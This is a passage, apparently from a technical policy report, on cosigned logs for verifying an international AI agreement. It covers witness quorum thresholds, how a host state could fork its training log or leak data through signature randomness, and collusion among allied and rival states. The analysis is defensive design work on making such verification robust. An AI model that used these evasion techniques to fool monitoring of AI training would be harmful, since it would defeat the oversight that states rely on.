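Requiring deterministic signatures, in which the signer may choose nothing at random, is an obvious remedy, but outsiders cannot check compliance without the secret key. The widely used scheme Ed25519 is deterministic and computes the equivalent of *r* from the message and the secret key. A could ask a tap to sign the same message twice and would catch it if the signatures differed, but a rigged tap could pass this test by choosing *r* with a fixed rule of its own. ML-DSA-44, the quantum-resistant scheme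 mentioned earlier, has the same weakness, because its standard permits both deterministic and randomised signing and verifiers cannot tell which was used.

Outsiders can check more if the scheme allows only one valid signature for each message. RSA, an older scheme, has this property if it formats messages by a fixed rule and the signer's key is well formed. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signer could not have chosen a different signature. However, a large quantum computer would break RSA, so states that want signatures to last for decades have to weigh this benefit against that risk.

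Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, offers another solution, in which both sides choose the random number. The signer first picks a number and sends an encrypted copy, which commits the signer to it. An inspector, whom Desmedt calls an active warden, replies with a second number. The signer must use the product of the two, which neither side can control, and then reveals the first number so that the warden can check. Desmedt suggests the host country as warden, so A would supervise the signatures of B's taps, while B would have to be the warden for A's own checkpoints.

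The signer can still leak information. It can convey one bit by breaking off the procedure, though the warden will notice. It can also vary the timing of its messages, or hide a short message in its public key when it first publishes the key. To address timing, Cankaya and colleagues have a warden device re-time the hashes on their way to the verifier. For network traffic, they have the two sides fill the free fields of each packet's header with random numbers generated by joint coin flips. They decided against fixed values because attackers who can predict these fields can hijack connections.

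A's log can also leak information, whatever signature scheme is used. If A pads the log with random strings, it can keep trying new ones until the root begins with 20 bits of its choice. This takes about a million attempts, which a computer can easily make. To prevent this, the padding would also have to come from joint coin flips.

### What the test-ban network adopted

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. Craft proposed a system for managing the keys in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

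Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes a project that began in 1999 for an unnamed organisation. The organisation's stations measure compounds in the air and vibrations in the earth and oceans for governments that may not trust each other. This description fits the test-ban network. Devices at each station sign the data as close to the sensor as possible. Every frame of streamed data carries a 40-byte signature made with DSS, the US government's signature standard at the time.

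The rival states share control over the certificates that link each public key to its station, but they do not sign each frame. Several operators must request the same certificate before the system issues it, and no one may work alone on crucial equipment. The designers considered threshold signing, which splits a secret key among *n* holders so that at least *m* of them must cooperate to use it. They dropped it because it would have been hard to run at remote stations, no practical version existed for DSS, and researchers had found that in some schemes two holders could forge a signature however large *m* was.

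Several member states insisted on DSS because, in principle, its keys can only sign. An RSA key can also encrypt, and many governments restricted the export of encryption at the time. By Simmons's reasoning, the choice was odd because DSS signatures contain a free random number, much like ElGamal's *r*.

Some detectors deep underground could not produce a standard certificate request, so observers on site had to collect the public key and vouch for it. The system's keys also need continual upkeep. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announces an April 2026 course to teach station operators to generate keys and install certificates.

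An AI agreement would need similar control over its list of keys. If A could replace the public key that N has on file for B, A could sign checkpoints in B's name. Several states, including rivals, should therefore have to approve every change to the list.

### From the seismometer to the log

Some of Simmons's requirements are easier to meet with a cosigned log than with a sensor. B needs to trust only its own part, and it can keep its witness key in a vault in its capital. A sensor's key has to sit in a box on A's soil, where A's engineers have years to try to open it, and the taps have the same problem.

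The requirement that nothing be secret conflicts with the purpose of the log. A can show the world its seismic readings with little harm, but its log entries may describe valuable research, so B gets only their hashes. A can still inspect everything sent to B, except anything hidden in the signatures.

A forgery requires A and all seven witnesses to collude only if the relying party demands all their signatures. If it accepts fewer, fewer conspirators are enough. But demanding every signature lets any witness stop the log by refusing to sign, which conflicts with the requirement that nobody can do damage alone. This problem hardly arises with a seismometer, because it signs automatically and B wants its data.

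N can check the signatures for itself, so the last requirement carries over well. But states can agree that data are authentic and still dispute what the data mean, as they did over a 1997 tremor under the Kara Sea. Crawford and Chadwick give the example of a state that presents contamination from an accident like Chernobyl as evidence of hostile military activity.

The analogy fails because Simmons assumes a working sensor, which leaves tampering with the data as the only way to cheat. An explosion shakes the ground under B's seismometer regardless of what A wants recorded. But A writes many of the entries in its AI log itself, and they can be false from the start. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, distinguishes confidence that the equipment reports accurately from assurance that the data came from that equipment, at the right time and unaltered. Cosignatures help only with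 the second. B can also check independently for a large explosion using seismometers in other countries, but a training run leaves no such trace abroad.

The taps are the closest equivalent to a seismometer, since they record signals on a cable regardless of what A writes in its log. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe that the host and the monitor both want to be the last to handle the device, for fear that the other will tamper with it. They propose that the two sides design the device together and that the host then inspect several copies. The monitor picks one at random for use and takes another home to dismantle. If A had rigged one tap out of ten, B would have a one in ten chance of installing it, but if A had rigged all ten, B could find the evidence in the tap it took apart. Both sides have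 to guard every copy in the meantime, and MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive.

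## How many independent witnesses are needed

Requiring all seven cosignatures makes a fork hardest but gives every witness a veto. If relying parties accept any three instead, A can fork the log by sending R6 to three witnesses and R6\* to three others, and all six will sign in good faith. Computer scientists have studied this trade-off since around 1980, because machines that keep copies of the same data must also stay consistent when some crash and others send false messages.

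The arithmetic is simplest if witnesses fail independently, meaning one witness's dishonesty doesn't make any other more likely to cheat. Allied states will often violate this assumption, so the numbers of witnesses calculated from it are minimums.

### Two conditions

Let *n* be the number of witnesses and *k* the number of cosignatures the quorum rule requires. Up to *f* witnesses may double-sign, and up to *w* may fail to sign because they refuse or are offline.

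To fork the log, A needs *k* signatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2*k* in total. There are only *n* witnesses, so at least 2*k* − *n* of them must sign both. An honest witness never does that. A fork is therefore impossible if

2*k* − *n* > *f*

The log must also keep going when *w* signatures are missing, which means that

*n* − *w* ≥ *k*

All of these are whole numbers, so preventing forks takes a 2*k* of at least *n* + *f* + 1. Keeping the log going limits 2*k* to 2*n* − 2*w*. Both are possible only if 2*n* − 2*w* is at least *n* + *f* + 1, which simplifies to

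*n* ≥ *f* + 2*w* + 1

With the smallest possible *n*, the right *k* is *f* + *w* + 1.

| May double-sign (*f*) | May fail to sign (*w*) | Witnesses (*n*) | Signatures to demand (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Each missing signature that relying parties accept adds two to the number of witnesses needed, while each double-signer adds one, because A can use the allowance for missing signatures on both sides of a fork. If relying parties accept *w* missing signatures, A can leave *w* honest witnesses off one side and *w* different ones off the other. The *f* dishonest witnesses sign both. With 2*w* + *f* + 1 witnesses, one honest witness is left over, and A would need its signature on both sides.

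Lamport (2002), in *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus*, gave the same formula for a harder problem, in which machines must agree on one value even if the proposer is malicious. Earlier work had either ignored malicious machines or set a single limit for all failures. Lamport used separate limits, and noted that a designer who cares more about consistency than progress could plan for more malicious machines than unresponsive ones.

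For most systems, it is more realistic to expect machines to go silent more often than they send false messages. *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) describes working software built on that expectation, with one limit for total failures and another for failures that involve false messages. The system needs six machines to survive two failures of which one may involve false messages, against five if machines only ever crash. A treaty designed to tolerate two missing signatures and one double-signer would likewise need six witnesses, and would require four signatures. If more witnesses than expected go silent, the log stops, but their silence can't help A fork it.

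A dishonest witness may double-sign or refuse to sign, whichever suits it. It then counts towards both *f* and *w*, and the formula becomes *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Niels Möller (2023) made this assumption in a message to Sigsum's developers and found that *k* must be more than two thirds of *n*, for example three of four, five of seven, or seven of ten. With fewer than four witnesses, the rule has to require every signature.

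### One fork that succeeds and one that fails

Suppose that relying parties accept any four of the seven signatures, a simple majority, and that A1 is the only dishonest witness. All seven have signed R4. A then proceeds as follows:

1. A sends R6 and the proof h45 to B, B1 and B2. The proof fits the root they have on file, so they sign.
2. A sends R6\* and the proof h45\* to A2, N and M. This proof also fits R4, so they sign.
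3. A1 signs R6, ignores its own records, and signs R6\* as well.

Although six of the seven witnesses followed the rules, each of the two checkpoints now has four signatures, and a relying party will accept whichever one it receives.

Now suppose that relying parties demand five signatures, and that A2 agrees to double-sign too.

| Witness | Four signatures demanded, A1 dishonest | Five signatures demanded, A1 and A2 dishonest |
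|---|---|---|
| A1 | R6 and R6* | R6 and R6* |
| A2 | R6* | R6 and R6* |
| B | R6 | R6 |
| B1 | R6 | R6 |
| B2 | R6 | R6 |
| N | R6* | R6* |
| M | R6* | R6* |
| **Signatures on R6** | 4 | 5 |
| **Signatures on R6\*** | 4 | 4 |
| **Result** | Fork succeeds | Fork fails |

R6\* is one signature short, and A can't fix this by dividing up the honest witnesses differently. Each side needs three honest signatures besides those of the two accomplices, for a total of six. There are only five honest witnesses, so A would need a third accomplice.

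The failed attempt also damages A's log. N and M have signed R6\*, so they can never sign anything that extends R6. Every later checkpoint on R6's branch will need the signatures of all of A1, A2, B, B1 and B2, so B can block any new checkpoint there by refusing to sign it.

An honest host can end up in the same position by mistake. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for website certificates, gives the example of an operator that loses some of its data and signs two inconsistent copies of its log. The operator should then open a new numbered log, and everyone should treat the change as an incident to investigate. Under a treaty, the other members should also have to approve the new log, so that A can't abandon an awkward history whenever it likes.

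### Catching a fork later

Some transparency projects accept weaker rules than these. Dahlberg (2025) suggested that people who verify signatures from one Sigsum log should accept any 8 of 15 witnesses. Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and a single witness could get both sides of a fork accepted. Seven honest witnesses would sign one side, the other seven would sign the other, and the compromised witness would sign both, giving each side the required eight signatures. By Möller's earlier formula, the threshold should have been 11.

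Möller still thought eight was a reasonable starting point. The 15 witnesses were ArmoredWitness devices, and the easiest way to attack them was probably through their software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one. Dahlberg replied that the rule was meant only for users who verify signatures, and that monitors, who watch the log, would behave differently.

A monitor can collect the latest checkpoint from every witness and compare them. The IETF recommends this even when relying parties need only one signature out of three, because a dishonest host might show each witness a different log. Relying parties may accept a fork for a while, but the monitor will see that the checkpoints conflict.

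Catching a fork later may suit a treaty better than a browser. A user whose browser accepts a fraudulent certificate can lose a password within seconds. If N accepts R6\* on Monday and hears about R6 on Friday, A has gained four days in a training run that may take months. To catch the fork later, N only needs to know that at least one honest witness has the same checkpoint on file, which takes *f* + 1 signatures, or three if two witnesses may be dishonest. Someone must then compare the checkpoints, and B is an obvious candidate.

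N could demand more signatures before doing something it can't easily undo, such as lifting sanctions. Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019), in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a system in which each user chooses a threshold. A user might wait for more votes before accepting a million-dollar payment than a five-dollar one. *Orcaella* (2026) similarly lets users tolerate more double-signers if they accept two extra message delays.

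When two relying parties use different thresholds, their quorums share at least as many witnesses as the sum of the thresholds minus *n*. If N requires six signatures out of seven and M requires four, they share at least three witnesses, so two double-signers can't put N and M on opposite sides of a fork. Two countries that each require four are sure to share only one. A high threshold therefore gives N some protection even if other countries set low ones, but it doesn't protect those countries from being split from one another.

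### What an extra signature costs

With seven witnesses, the choice of *k* has these effects:

| Signatures to demand | Double-signers tolerated | Missing signatures tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

Each extra signature required protects against two more double-signers but leaves room for one fewer missing signature. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which witnesses N distrusts. Malkhi and colleagues use the term "alive-but-corrupt" for participants that will attack the system's consistency if they can but otherwise help keep it running, such as someone who could profit from spending the same money twice but gains nothing if the payment system stops. A1 and A2 fit this description because they might help A fork its log but are unlikely to want to stall it. If N is mainly worried about witnesses like these, it should require six signatures.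 If N expects B to refuse to sign, perhaps to put pressure on A, six leaves little margin, because an outage at any other witness would then stop the log.

If all seven witnesses must sign, one honest witness is enough to prevent a fork, and N doesn't need to know which one it is. But any witness can also block a checkpoint, either by refusing to sign or because of an ordinary fault. If each witness is online 99% of the time, all seven are online together only 93% of the time, so a daily checkpoint would fail on the first attempt about 25 days a year.

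At the other extreme, A and B might make B the only witness. This would satisfy B, which trusts itself, but every other country would have to trust B alone. B would also have the only veto, and A would have no other witness to turn to if B refused to sign. To fork the log, A would only have to steal B's key or offer B enough to make it collude. If N's signature were also required, one dishonest witness would no longer be enough for a fork, but either witness could veto.

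A relying party can also require a specific witness's signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that Google's Chrome browser, for example, might accept a log only if a witness run by Google has signed it. Likewise, B could require any five signatures that include its own, while N accepts any five. By withholding its signature, B could then delay its own acceptance of A's log but not N's.

### Witnesses that go offline

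A lemma by Meiklejohn and colleagues gives the same threshold as the derivation above. They allow *F* of the witnesses to be dishonest and write the total as *VF* + 1, so a larger *V* means more witnesses for each dishonest one. A client needs (*V* + 1)*F*/2 + 1 signatures. If two checkpoints each have that many, they have (*V* + 1)*F* + 2 signatures in total, which is *F* + 1 more than there are witnesses. At least *F* + 1 witnesses must therefore have signed both checkpoints, and at least one of them is honest.

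Substituting *n* = *VF* + 1 and *f* = *F* into the condition that 2*k* is at least *n* + *f* + 1 gives the same smallest *k*, (*V* + 1)*F*/2 + 1. When *V* is 3, there are 3*F* + 1 witnesses and a client needs 2*F* + 1 signatures, or three of four when *F* is 1 and five of seven when *F* is 2.

They also calculate how often honest witnesses have to be online for the log to keep moving. The minimum share of the time is

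((*V* + 3)*F* + 2) / (2(*VF* + 1))

When *V* is 3, the upper and lower bounds are both 6*F* + 2, so every honest witness must be online all the time. For example, if two of seven witnesses are dishonest and stay silent, only five are left, and the rule requires five.

Meiklejohn and colleagues consider perfect uptime unrealistic, so they simulated witnesses that were online between 85% and 99% of the time. In the slow scenario mentioned earlier, a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the rest were online 90% of the time, close to the minimum the formula allows. They concluded that having more witnesses is important if each one is often offline.

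With two more witnesses, A's daily checkpoints would fail on the first attempt much less often. Suppose again that two witnesses are dishonest and silent, and that each honest one is online 99% of the time. If five of seven witnesses must sign, all five honest ones have to be online, and the first attempt fails about 18 days a year. If six of nine must sign, any six of the seven honest witnesses are enough, and the first attempt fails less than once a year. The formula for *n* also gives nine witnesses when allowing for two double-signers and three missing signatures. In practice, A could usually try again an hour later, but failed attempts matter more if the treaty counts a late checkpoint as a violation.

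Adding a witness can also make a fork easier. If an eighth state joined and relying parties still required only five signatures, two quorums might share only two witnesses, and A1 and A2 could again fork the log by themselves. Möller warns about this five-of-eight case, which can tolerate only one dishonest witness. The treaty would have to raise the threshold to six when the new member joined, and every relying party would have to switch to the new list and threshold. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove their protection against forks only for parties that use the same set of witnesses, and leave changes to that set for future research.

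### Three thousand witnesses or seven states

With more witnesses, a log can tolerate more dishonest ones. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes CoSi, a system that combines thousands of cosignatures into one about the size of a single signature. In a test, it collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. Syta and colleagues say that with more than 3,000 witnesses checking each log entry, up to 1,000 could collude without being able to fork the log. By the same formula as before, if 1,000 of 3,001 witnesses are dishonest, a relying party has to demand 2,001 signatures.

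Thousands of separate organisations would be hard to corrupt as witnesses, because an attacker would have to bribe or hack more than a thousand of them, and any one of them might reveal the attack. A's log has only seven witnesses, all of them states, and three dishonest governments are enough to fork it. Their leaders could agree to do so in a single meeting.

Running more machines wouldn't change this. If the seven states ran 3,001 witness servers between them, each would have about 430, and three governments would control nearly 1,300. Syta and colleagues warn of a similar problem if anyone can join, because an attacker could sign up enough fake witnesses to meet the threshold. For a treaty, it makes sense to count the governments that control the keys.

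The number of governments limits how many states can witness A's log. If A belongs to the United Nations, there are 192 other members. If all of them witnessed the log, it could tolerate 63 dishonest states, and relying parties would demand 129 signatures. With the quantum-resistant signatures described earlier, these would take up about 312 kilobytes per checkpoint. That is manageable without CoSi, and Syta and colleagues consider separate signatures practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses. CoSi's compact signatures also rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer would break.

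Universities, newspapers and companies could also serve as witnesses, though a government may be able to force those on its territory to sign. They would be most useful where they can refuse their government's orders and no other witness answers to the same government.

### Relying parties that are also witnesses

These thresholds are for an outsider who has to judge a checkpoint by its signatures. Most members of the treaty would be witnesses themselves, so they would rely less on other witnesses. B's own records already show whether A has rewritten the history that B saw. If B demands five signatures out of seven, it supplies one itself, which nobody else can withhold, and needs four from the other six.

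B needs even less, a single outside signature, if it only wants to know whether N has the same log. Suppose B and N each accept only checkpoints that they have signed themselves. B holds R6 and receives N's signature on it. If N is honest, it can't also have accepted R6\*, so B knows that N has the same log. If N is dishonest and has signed both, A hasn't deceived N, and B has no reason to protect N. This argument is an inference from how honest witnesses behave and does not come from the engineering literature.

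Seven states could all check one another in this way, making 21 pairs. If B refused to sign, only the six pairs that include B would be left in doubt. N could still confirm that it had the same log as M, so B's refusal wouldn't stop the log for everyone.

An outsider can't use this shortcut. A court that hears a dispute ten years later has signed nothing and has no old checkpoints of its own. If it thinks two of the seven witnesses may have been dishonest, it still needs five signatures.

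## Allied witnesses, collusion and what independence means

Requiring five signatures out of seven prevents a fork as long as no more than two witnesses double-sign. How likely that limit is to hold depends on why a witness would double-sign. If A1 does it because an official took a bribe, A2 is no more likely to follow, but if A1 does it because A asked its allies for help, A2 has probably had the same request. Seven witnesses from different states with separate keys may still not be independent, because independence here means having no common cause for double-signing or refusing to sign.

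### Causes that witnesses can share

Engineers working on Certificate Transparency had a similar problem in 2017. They wanted browsers to require proof from several logs and had to decide when two logs were different enough to count separately. *Log diversity requirements group at the CT policy days* (Messeri, 2017) records four ways the group said logs could differ: the company in charge, the geopolitical influence on that company, the log's software, and its infrastructure, including the staff with access to it.

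The group also asked how anyone could check that operators are independent. Their headquarters are public, and an operator can't easily hide where its servers are, though it has an incentive to admit to having them in as few countries as possible. Outsiders can learn little about the software. For links between companies, one suggestion was to accept each operator's word and "be angry if claim is proven incorrect".

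Governments have more ways of being connected than companies do, and some of them are secret by design:

| Shared cause | What it could do to A's log | Can other states check? |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | A1 and A2 double-sign because A asks them to; B1 and B2 refuse when B does | Treaties are mostly public, private promises are not |
| Intelligence sharing | A's spies help guard the keys of A1 and A2, and keep copies | Hardly |
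| Hardware or software | One flaw exposes every witness that uses the same product | Only if the states open their systems to each other |
| Hosting | One power cut or court order silences every server in the building | Mostly |
| Money | A pays both N and M to double-sign | Rarely in time |

Independence can be hard to arrange, even for a project whose whole purpose is trustworthiness. Sigsum's first policy for production use, from 2025, lists three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, acknowledges that the companies' shared parent is a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad also run the policy's two logs. According to slides from KTH, a Swedish university, Sigsum is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the log and "a few (not too many)" of the witnesses.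 The parent company could control all three witnesses by putting pressure on its subsidiaries.

Witnesses also need to be independent of the host. According to a comment in Firefox's source code on Searchfox, log operators must be independent of the authority that issued the certificate and of each other. A1 would meet neither requirement, because it depends on A and has the same reasons as A2 to help A.

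Witnesses can fail together without conspiring. Hardenize, a web security service, points out that most Certificate Transparency logs run the same code, so one critical flaw could compromise several of them. In January 2010, intruders controlled two of the seven servers that vote on the official list of relays in Tor, a network people use to browse anonymously. They were two servers short of the four needed to issue a list. The Tor Project concluded that the intruders only wanted the bandwidth and hadn't realised what they had broken into. If those seven servers had been witnesses to A's log, with a threshold of four, controlling one would have been enough to fork it.

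### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that each of the seven witnesses has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. With a threshold of five, A needs three double-signers. The chance that at least three witnesses are corrupt is

1 − 0.95^7 − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95^6 − 21 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^5 ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose that B, B1 and B2 all run witness software that B wrote, and that there is a 2% chance that A's hackers have found a flaw that lets them sign with all three keys. Those three signatures are all A needs. The chance of a fork rises to 2% + 98% × 0.4%, or about 2.4%, six times as high.

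This comparison is slightly unfair because the flaw also raises the total risk of failure for each of B, B1 and B2 from 5% to about 7%. But if their risks of failing separately fall just enough to bring each total back to 5%, the chance of a fork is still 2.2%, so nearly all of the increase comes from the three failing together.

Raising the threshold to six means A needs five double-signers. If the witnesses are independent, the chance of a fork falls to about 0.0006%. With the shared flaw it is about 0.03%, almost 50 times higher, because A starts with three of the five and needs only two more.

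Adding witnesses may not help. With ten independent witnesses and a threshold of seven, A needs four double-signers and has about a 0.1% chance of finding them. But if one of the three new members takes its software from B, the flaw gives A four keys at once, and the chance is back above 2%. A treaty secretariat that only counted members would still think the log had become safer.

Witnesses can also refuse to sign or go offline in groups. If B, B1 and B2 keep their servers in one building and that building loses power, only four witnesses are left and the log stops, however reliable each server was on its own.

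### Seven witnesses in four blocs

The seven witnesses form four blocs: A1 with A2, B with B1 and B2, N alone, and M alone. No simple threshold protects the log from both A's allies and B's.

- At five of seven, B, B1 and B2 can block every checkpoint, because only four other witnesses remain.
- At four of seven, they can't, but A's allies can support a fork. In the earlier example, A1 did so without A2's help.

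Some sets of three witnesses are far more likely to fail together than others, but counting signatures treats them all as equally likely to. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) instead starts with a list of the groups of servers that might fail together, for example because they are close to one another, belong to the same organisation or run on identical hardware and software. The system must then survive the failure of any one group on the list, whether its members stop responding or send false information.

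For signed data such as checkpoints, they found that this is possible only if no three groups on the list contain every server between them. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) still uses the same condition. To see why three blocs are too few, call them X, Y and Z:

1. X might refuse to sign, so relying parties have to accept checkpoints that only Y and Z have signed.
2. Y might refuse, so they also have to accept checkpoints that only X and Z have signed.
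3. A sends R6 to Y and Z, and R6\* to X and Z. If Z double-signs, relying parties will accept both.

Four blocs are enough if relying parties require signatures from three of them, as with four single witnesses. Forking the log then takes two dishonest blocs, and the log can continue if one bloc refuses to sign. When every witness is its own bloc and *f* of them may fail, the condition becomes the familiar requirement of more than 3*f* witnesses.

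Cold War diplomats repeatedly set up bodies with too few blocs. In September 1960, Khrushchev demanded that three secretaries, one each from the Western, communist and neutral camps, run the United Nations Secretariat. Time reported that Soviet delegates then pressed for this "troika" in other negotiations, including the nuclear test-ban talks, but persuaded few neutral countries because they were tired of the Soviet veto. If three such blocs witnessed a log, a single dishonest bloc could deceive relying parties that accepted any two signatures. If relying parties required all three, each bloc would have a veto.

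The commission that supervised the Korean armistice had four members. As Jonsson describes, the United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Ivanov (1955), the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, recorded hearing that the Swiss wanted a fifth member to make the number odd. This would have prevented tied votes, but even a truly unaligned member would only have added a third bloc.

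### Writing the rule for three of four blocs

If this rule is written carelessly, A could fork the log even when every witness is honest. Suppose relying parties accept a checkpoint if at least one member of each of three blocs has signed it. A sends R6 to A1, B and N, and R6\* to A2, B1 and M. Each checkpoint then has signatures from three blocs, and no witness has signed both.

Malkhi and Reiter avoid this by choosing a fixed set of servers to represent each bloc. For instance, B alone could sign for B, B1 and B2, and A1 could sign for itself and A2. The signatures of B1, B2 and A2 would then not count, which their governments might resent.

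Relying parties could also require a majority within each bloc. Any two majorities of B's bloc have at least one member in common, so the bloc can't appear on both sides of a fork unless somebody in it double-signs. Rudberg shows how Sigsum's policy files define groups of witnesses and require either all members or a given number. The documentation for a tool with similar rules, Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, explains that one group can be a member of another, and that a witness that signs twice counts only once. In that notation, the rule for A's log is four lines long:

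```
group  A-bloc  all  A1 A2
group  B-bloc  2    B B1 B2
group  panel   3    A-bloc B-bloc N M
quorum panel
```

The 2 in the second line allows one of B's servers to be offline, but it also lets A get the bloc's support for both R6 and R6\* by corrupting only one member. With A1, A2 and B1 on its side, A could send R6 to B and N, and R6\* to B2 and M. Changing the 2 to "all" would prevent this, but then the bloc could not give its support whenever one of its three servers failed.

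The rule also fails if A can buy N. A1, A2 and N then form one bloc, which leaves only three independent groups. A has its allies and N sign both checkpoints, then gets B's bloc to sign one and M to sign the other. Each checkpoint again has signatures from three of the four groups in the policy file, because the file still lists N as independent.

Adding one more independent state would fix this. With five groups and a threshold of four, A would need three groups to double-sign, and it has only two. The log could still keep running if any one group were lost. But the fix works only if the treaty's members suspect N in time, and N has a strong incentive to hide the payment.

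### Allies who may cheat and rivals who may refuse

Malkhi and Reiter assume that any bloc might fail either by double-signing or by refusing to sign. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for A's log. A1 and A2 might double-sign to protect A, but they have little reason to refuse, because that would stall their ally's log. B, B1 and B2 might refuse in order to put pressure on A, but they have little reason to double-sign, because that would help A hide its training runs from somebody.

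An ally that wants to protect A has to sign A's log, because a missing signature counts against A. The Korean commission worked differently. When inspections ended, Time reported that the communist members had obstructed them in North Korea wherever violations occurred. North Korea's allies protected it by refusing to do their job, which worked because a missing inspection left no trace of the violation.

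Witnesses like A1 and A2 are what the engineering literature calls "alive-but-corrupt" participants, mentioned earlier. Malkhi and colleagues treat them as dishonest when proving that the system stays consistent, and as honest when proving that it keeps running. The opposite would make sense for B and its allies. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) discusses machines that fit this description. Each has a protected processor, so an attacker can cut off its network connection but can't make it send contradictory messages. Unlike these machines, B is constrained only by its interests, not by hardware.

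If A's allies can be expected to sign whatever A sends them, their signatures add almost nothing to a relying party's protection. What remains is a choice among B, N and M. To keep the table short, B stands for its whole bloc:

| Signatures to demand, apart from A's allies | Who must double-sign for a fork | Who can stall the log |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | B |
| Both N and M | N and M | Either N or M |
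| Any two of B, N and M | Any one of them | Any two of them |
| B, or else both N and M | Nobody | B together with N or M |

Requiring B's signature protects well against forks as long as B stays hostile, but it also gives B a veto. Any rule without that veto has to accept some checkpoints that B's bloc has not signed. Those checkpoints carry signatures only from A1, A2, N and M, and because A1's and A2's signatures add little protection, protection against forks depends on N and M.

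The rule in the last row is unsafe, though a negotiator might well propose it. It asks B to sign but lets both unaligned states sign instead if B refuses. A could then send R6 to B and R6\* to N and M. All three would sign honestly, and relying parties would accept both checkpoints. To prevent this, N and M would have to confirm B's refusal with B before signing.

### How many unaligned states it takes

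A simple formula gives the number of unaligned states that would make an ordinary threshold work. Let A's log have *a* allied witnesses, *b* rivals and *u* unaligned ones, and assume for now that the unaligned states are honest and always online.

If all the rivals might refuse, relying parties can demand at most *a* + *u* signatures. Two sets of that size have at least 2(*a* + *u*) − (*a* + *b* + *u*) = *a* + *u* − *b* witnesses in common. To prevent a fork, this has to be more than the *a* allies who may double-sign, which means that

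*u* > *b*

The unaligned states have to outnumber the rivals. The number of allies doesn't matter, because each extra ally adds one signature to each side of a fork and also lets relying parties require one more signature.

The seven-witness panel fails this test because it has two unaligned states and three rivals. Adding two unaligned states would let it pass, with nine witnesses and a threshold of six, the same figures the earlier formula gave for two double-signers and three missing signatures. Removing a rival or two may be easier. B1 and B2 add little that B doesn't already provide, and without them N and M would outnumber B. The panel would then have five witnesses and a threshold of four. B might object that A still had two allies on the panel, but under this formula those allies give A no advantage.

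The disarmament talks that opened in Geneva in March 1962 are a precedent for a suitable panel. They had seats for five Western, five Eastern and eight non-aligned countries, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. If one of the Western countries ran a log and the other 17 countries witnessed it, the witnesses would be four allies, five rivals and eight non-aligned states. Relying parties could demand 12 signatures. The five rivals then couldn't stop the log by refusing to sign, and a fork would require seven witnesses to sign both versions, so the host would have to corrupt three non-aligned states as well as all four allies.

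That margin depends on the eight unaligned states having little in common. If they all bought their witness servers from one supplier, or relied on the host for loans, three might be no harder to corrupt than one. A threshold of 12 also could not be met if even one unaligned server were offline during a boycott by the rivals. A threshold of 11 could still be met with one offline, but then five double-signers would be enough, and the host would need only one unaligned state besides its allies.

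Browsers have moved away from mandatory signers. Chrome used to require every certificate to come with proof from a log run by Google. O'Brien (2022) announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that, for certificates issued from 15 April that year, Chrome would accept logs from any two distinct operators. The 2017 working group had worried that the system wouldn't scale if every browser required its own log plus some others. Two operators are enough for Chrome partly because its list contains companies with no particular reason to help each other cheat. B can't say that of A1 and A2, which is a good argument for counting distinct blocs rather than distinct signers.

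The sides also swap when B runs the log, so A, A1 and A2 become the likely refusers and B1 and B2 the likely double-signers. Relying parties therefore need a separate rule for each host. A Sigsum policy has only one quorum rule for all its logs. In *Policies and web-friendly format*, Giulio asked the project's developers why, and sketched a format in which each log has its own rule. States would need something like that format.

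### When rivals make a deal

The obvious objection to relying on B's hostility is that A and B might be secretly colluding. Both may want to train larger models than the treaty allows, and each may care more about staying ahead of everyone else than about catching the other.

Suppose relying parties require five signatures, one of which must be B's. B, A1 and A2 agree to double-sign. A sends R6 to B1 and B2, and R6\* to N and M. Each checkpoint now has five signatures including B's, and B's allies need not know about the deal. If the rule also required N's signature, this fork would fail, because an honest N would sign only one of the two checkpoints.

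But A and B have a safer way to cheat than double-signing, which leaves two contradictory signatures that could embarrass B for decades. Only B has taps in A's data centre and enough computers to rerun A's work. A can enter a false figure in its log, show everyone the same history, and rely on B not to challenge the entry. All seven witnesses will then sign a single, consistent log, and B's failure to challenge the entry will leave no evidence. No quorum rule prevents this. N and M would need their own taps and computers, or the right to choose some of the records that B has to check.

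For the same reason, agreements between rivals to trade favors undermine B's signature less than they first appear to. B would rarely need to double-sign to keep its side of the bargain, so its signature is still good evidence that the log has one history, though poor evidence that anyone has examined the contents closely.

### When alliances change

Alliances can also shift during a treaty that lasts for decades. N might join A's alliance, or A1 might fall out with A and start refusing to cosign. A rule that names the blocs will then be out of date, and changing it requires the consent of states that benefit from it.

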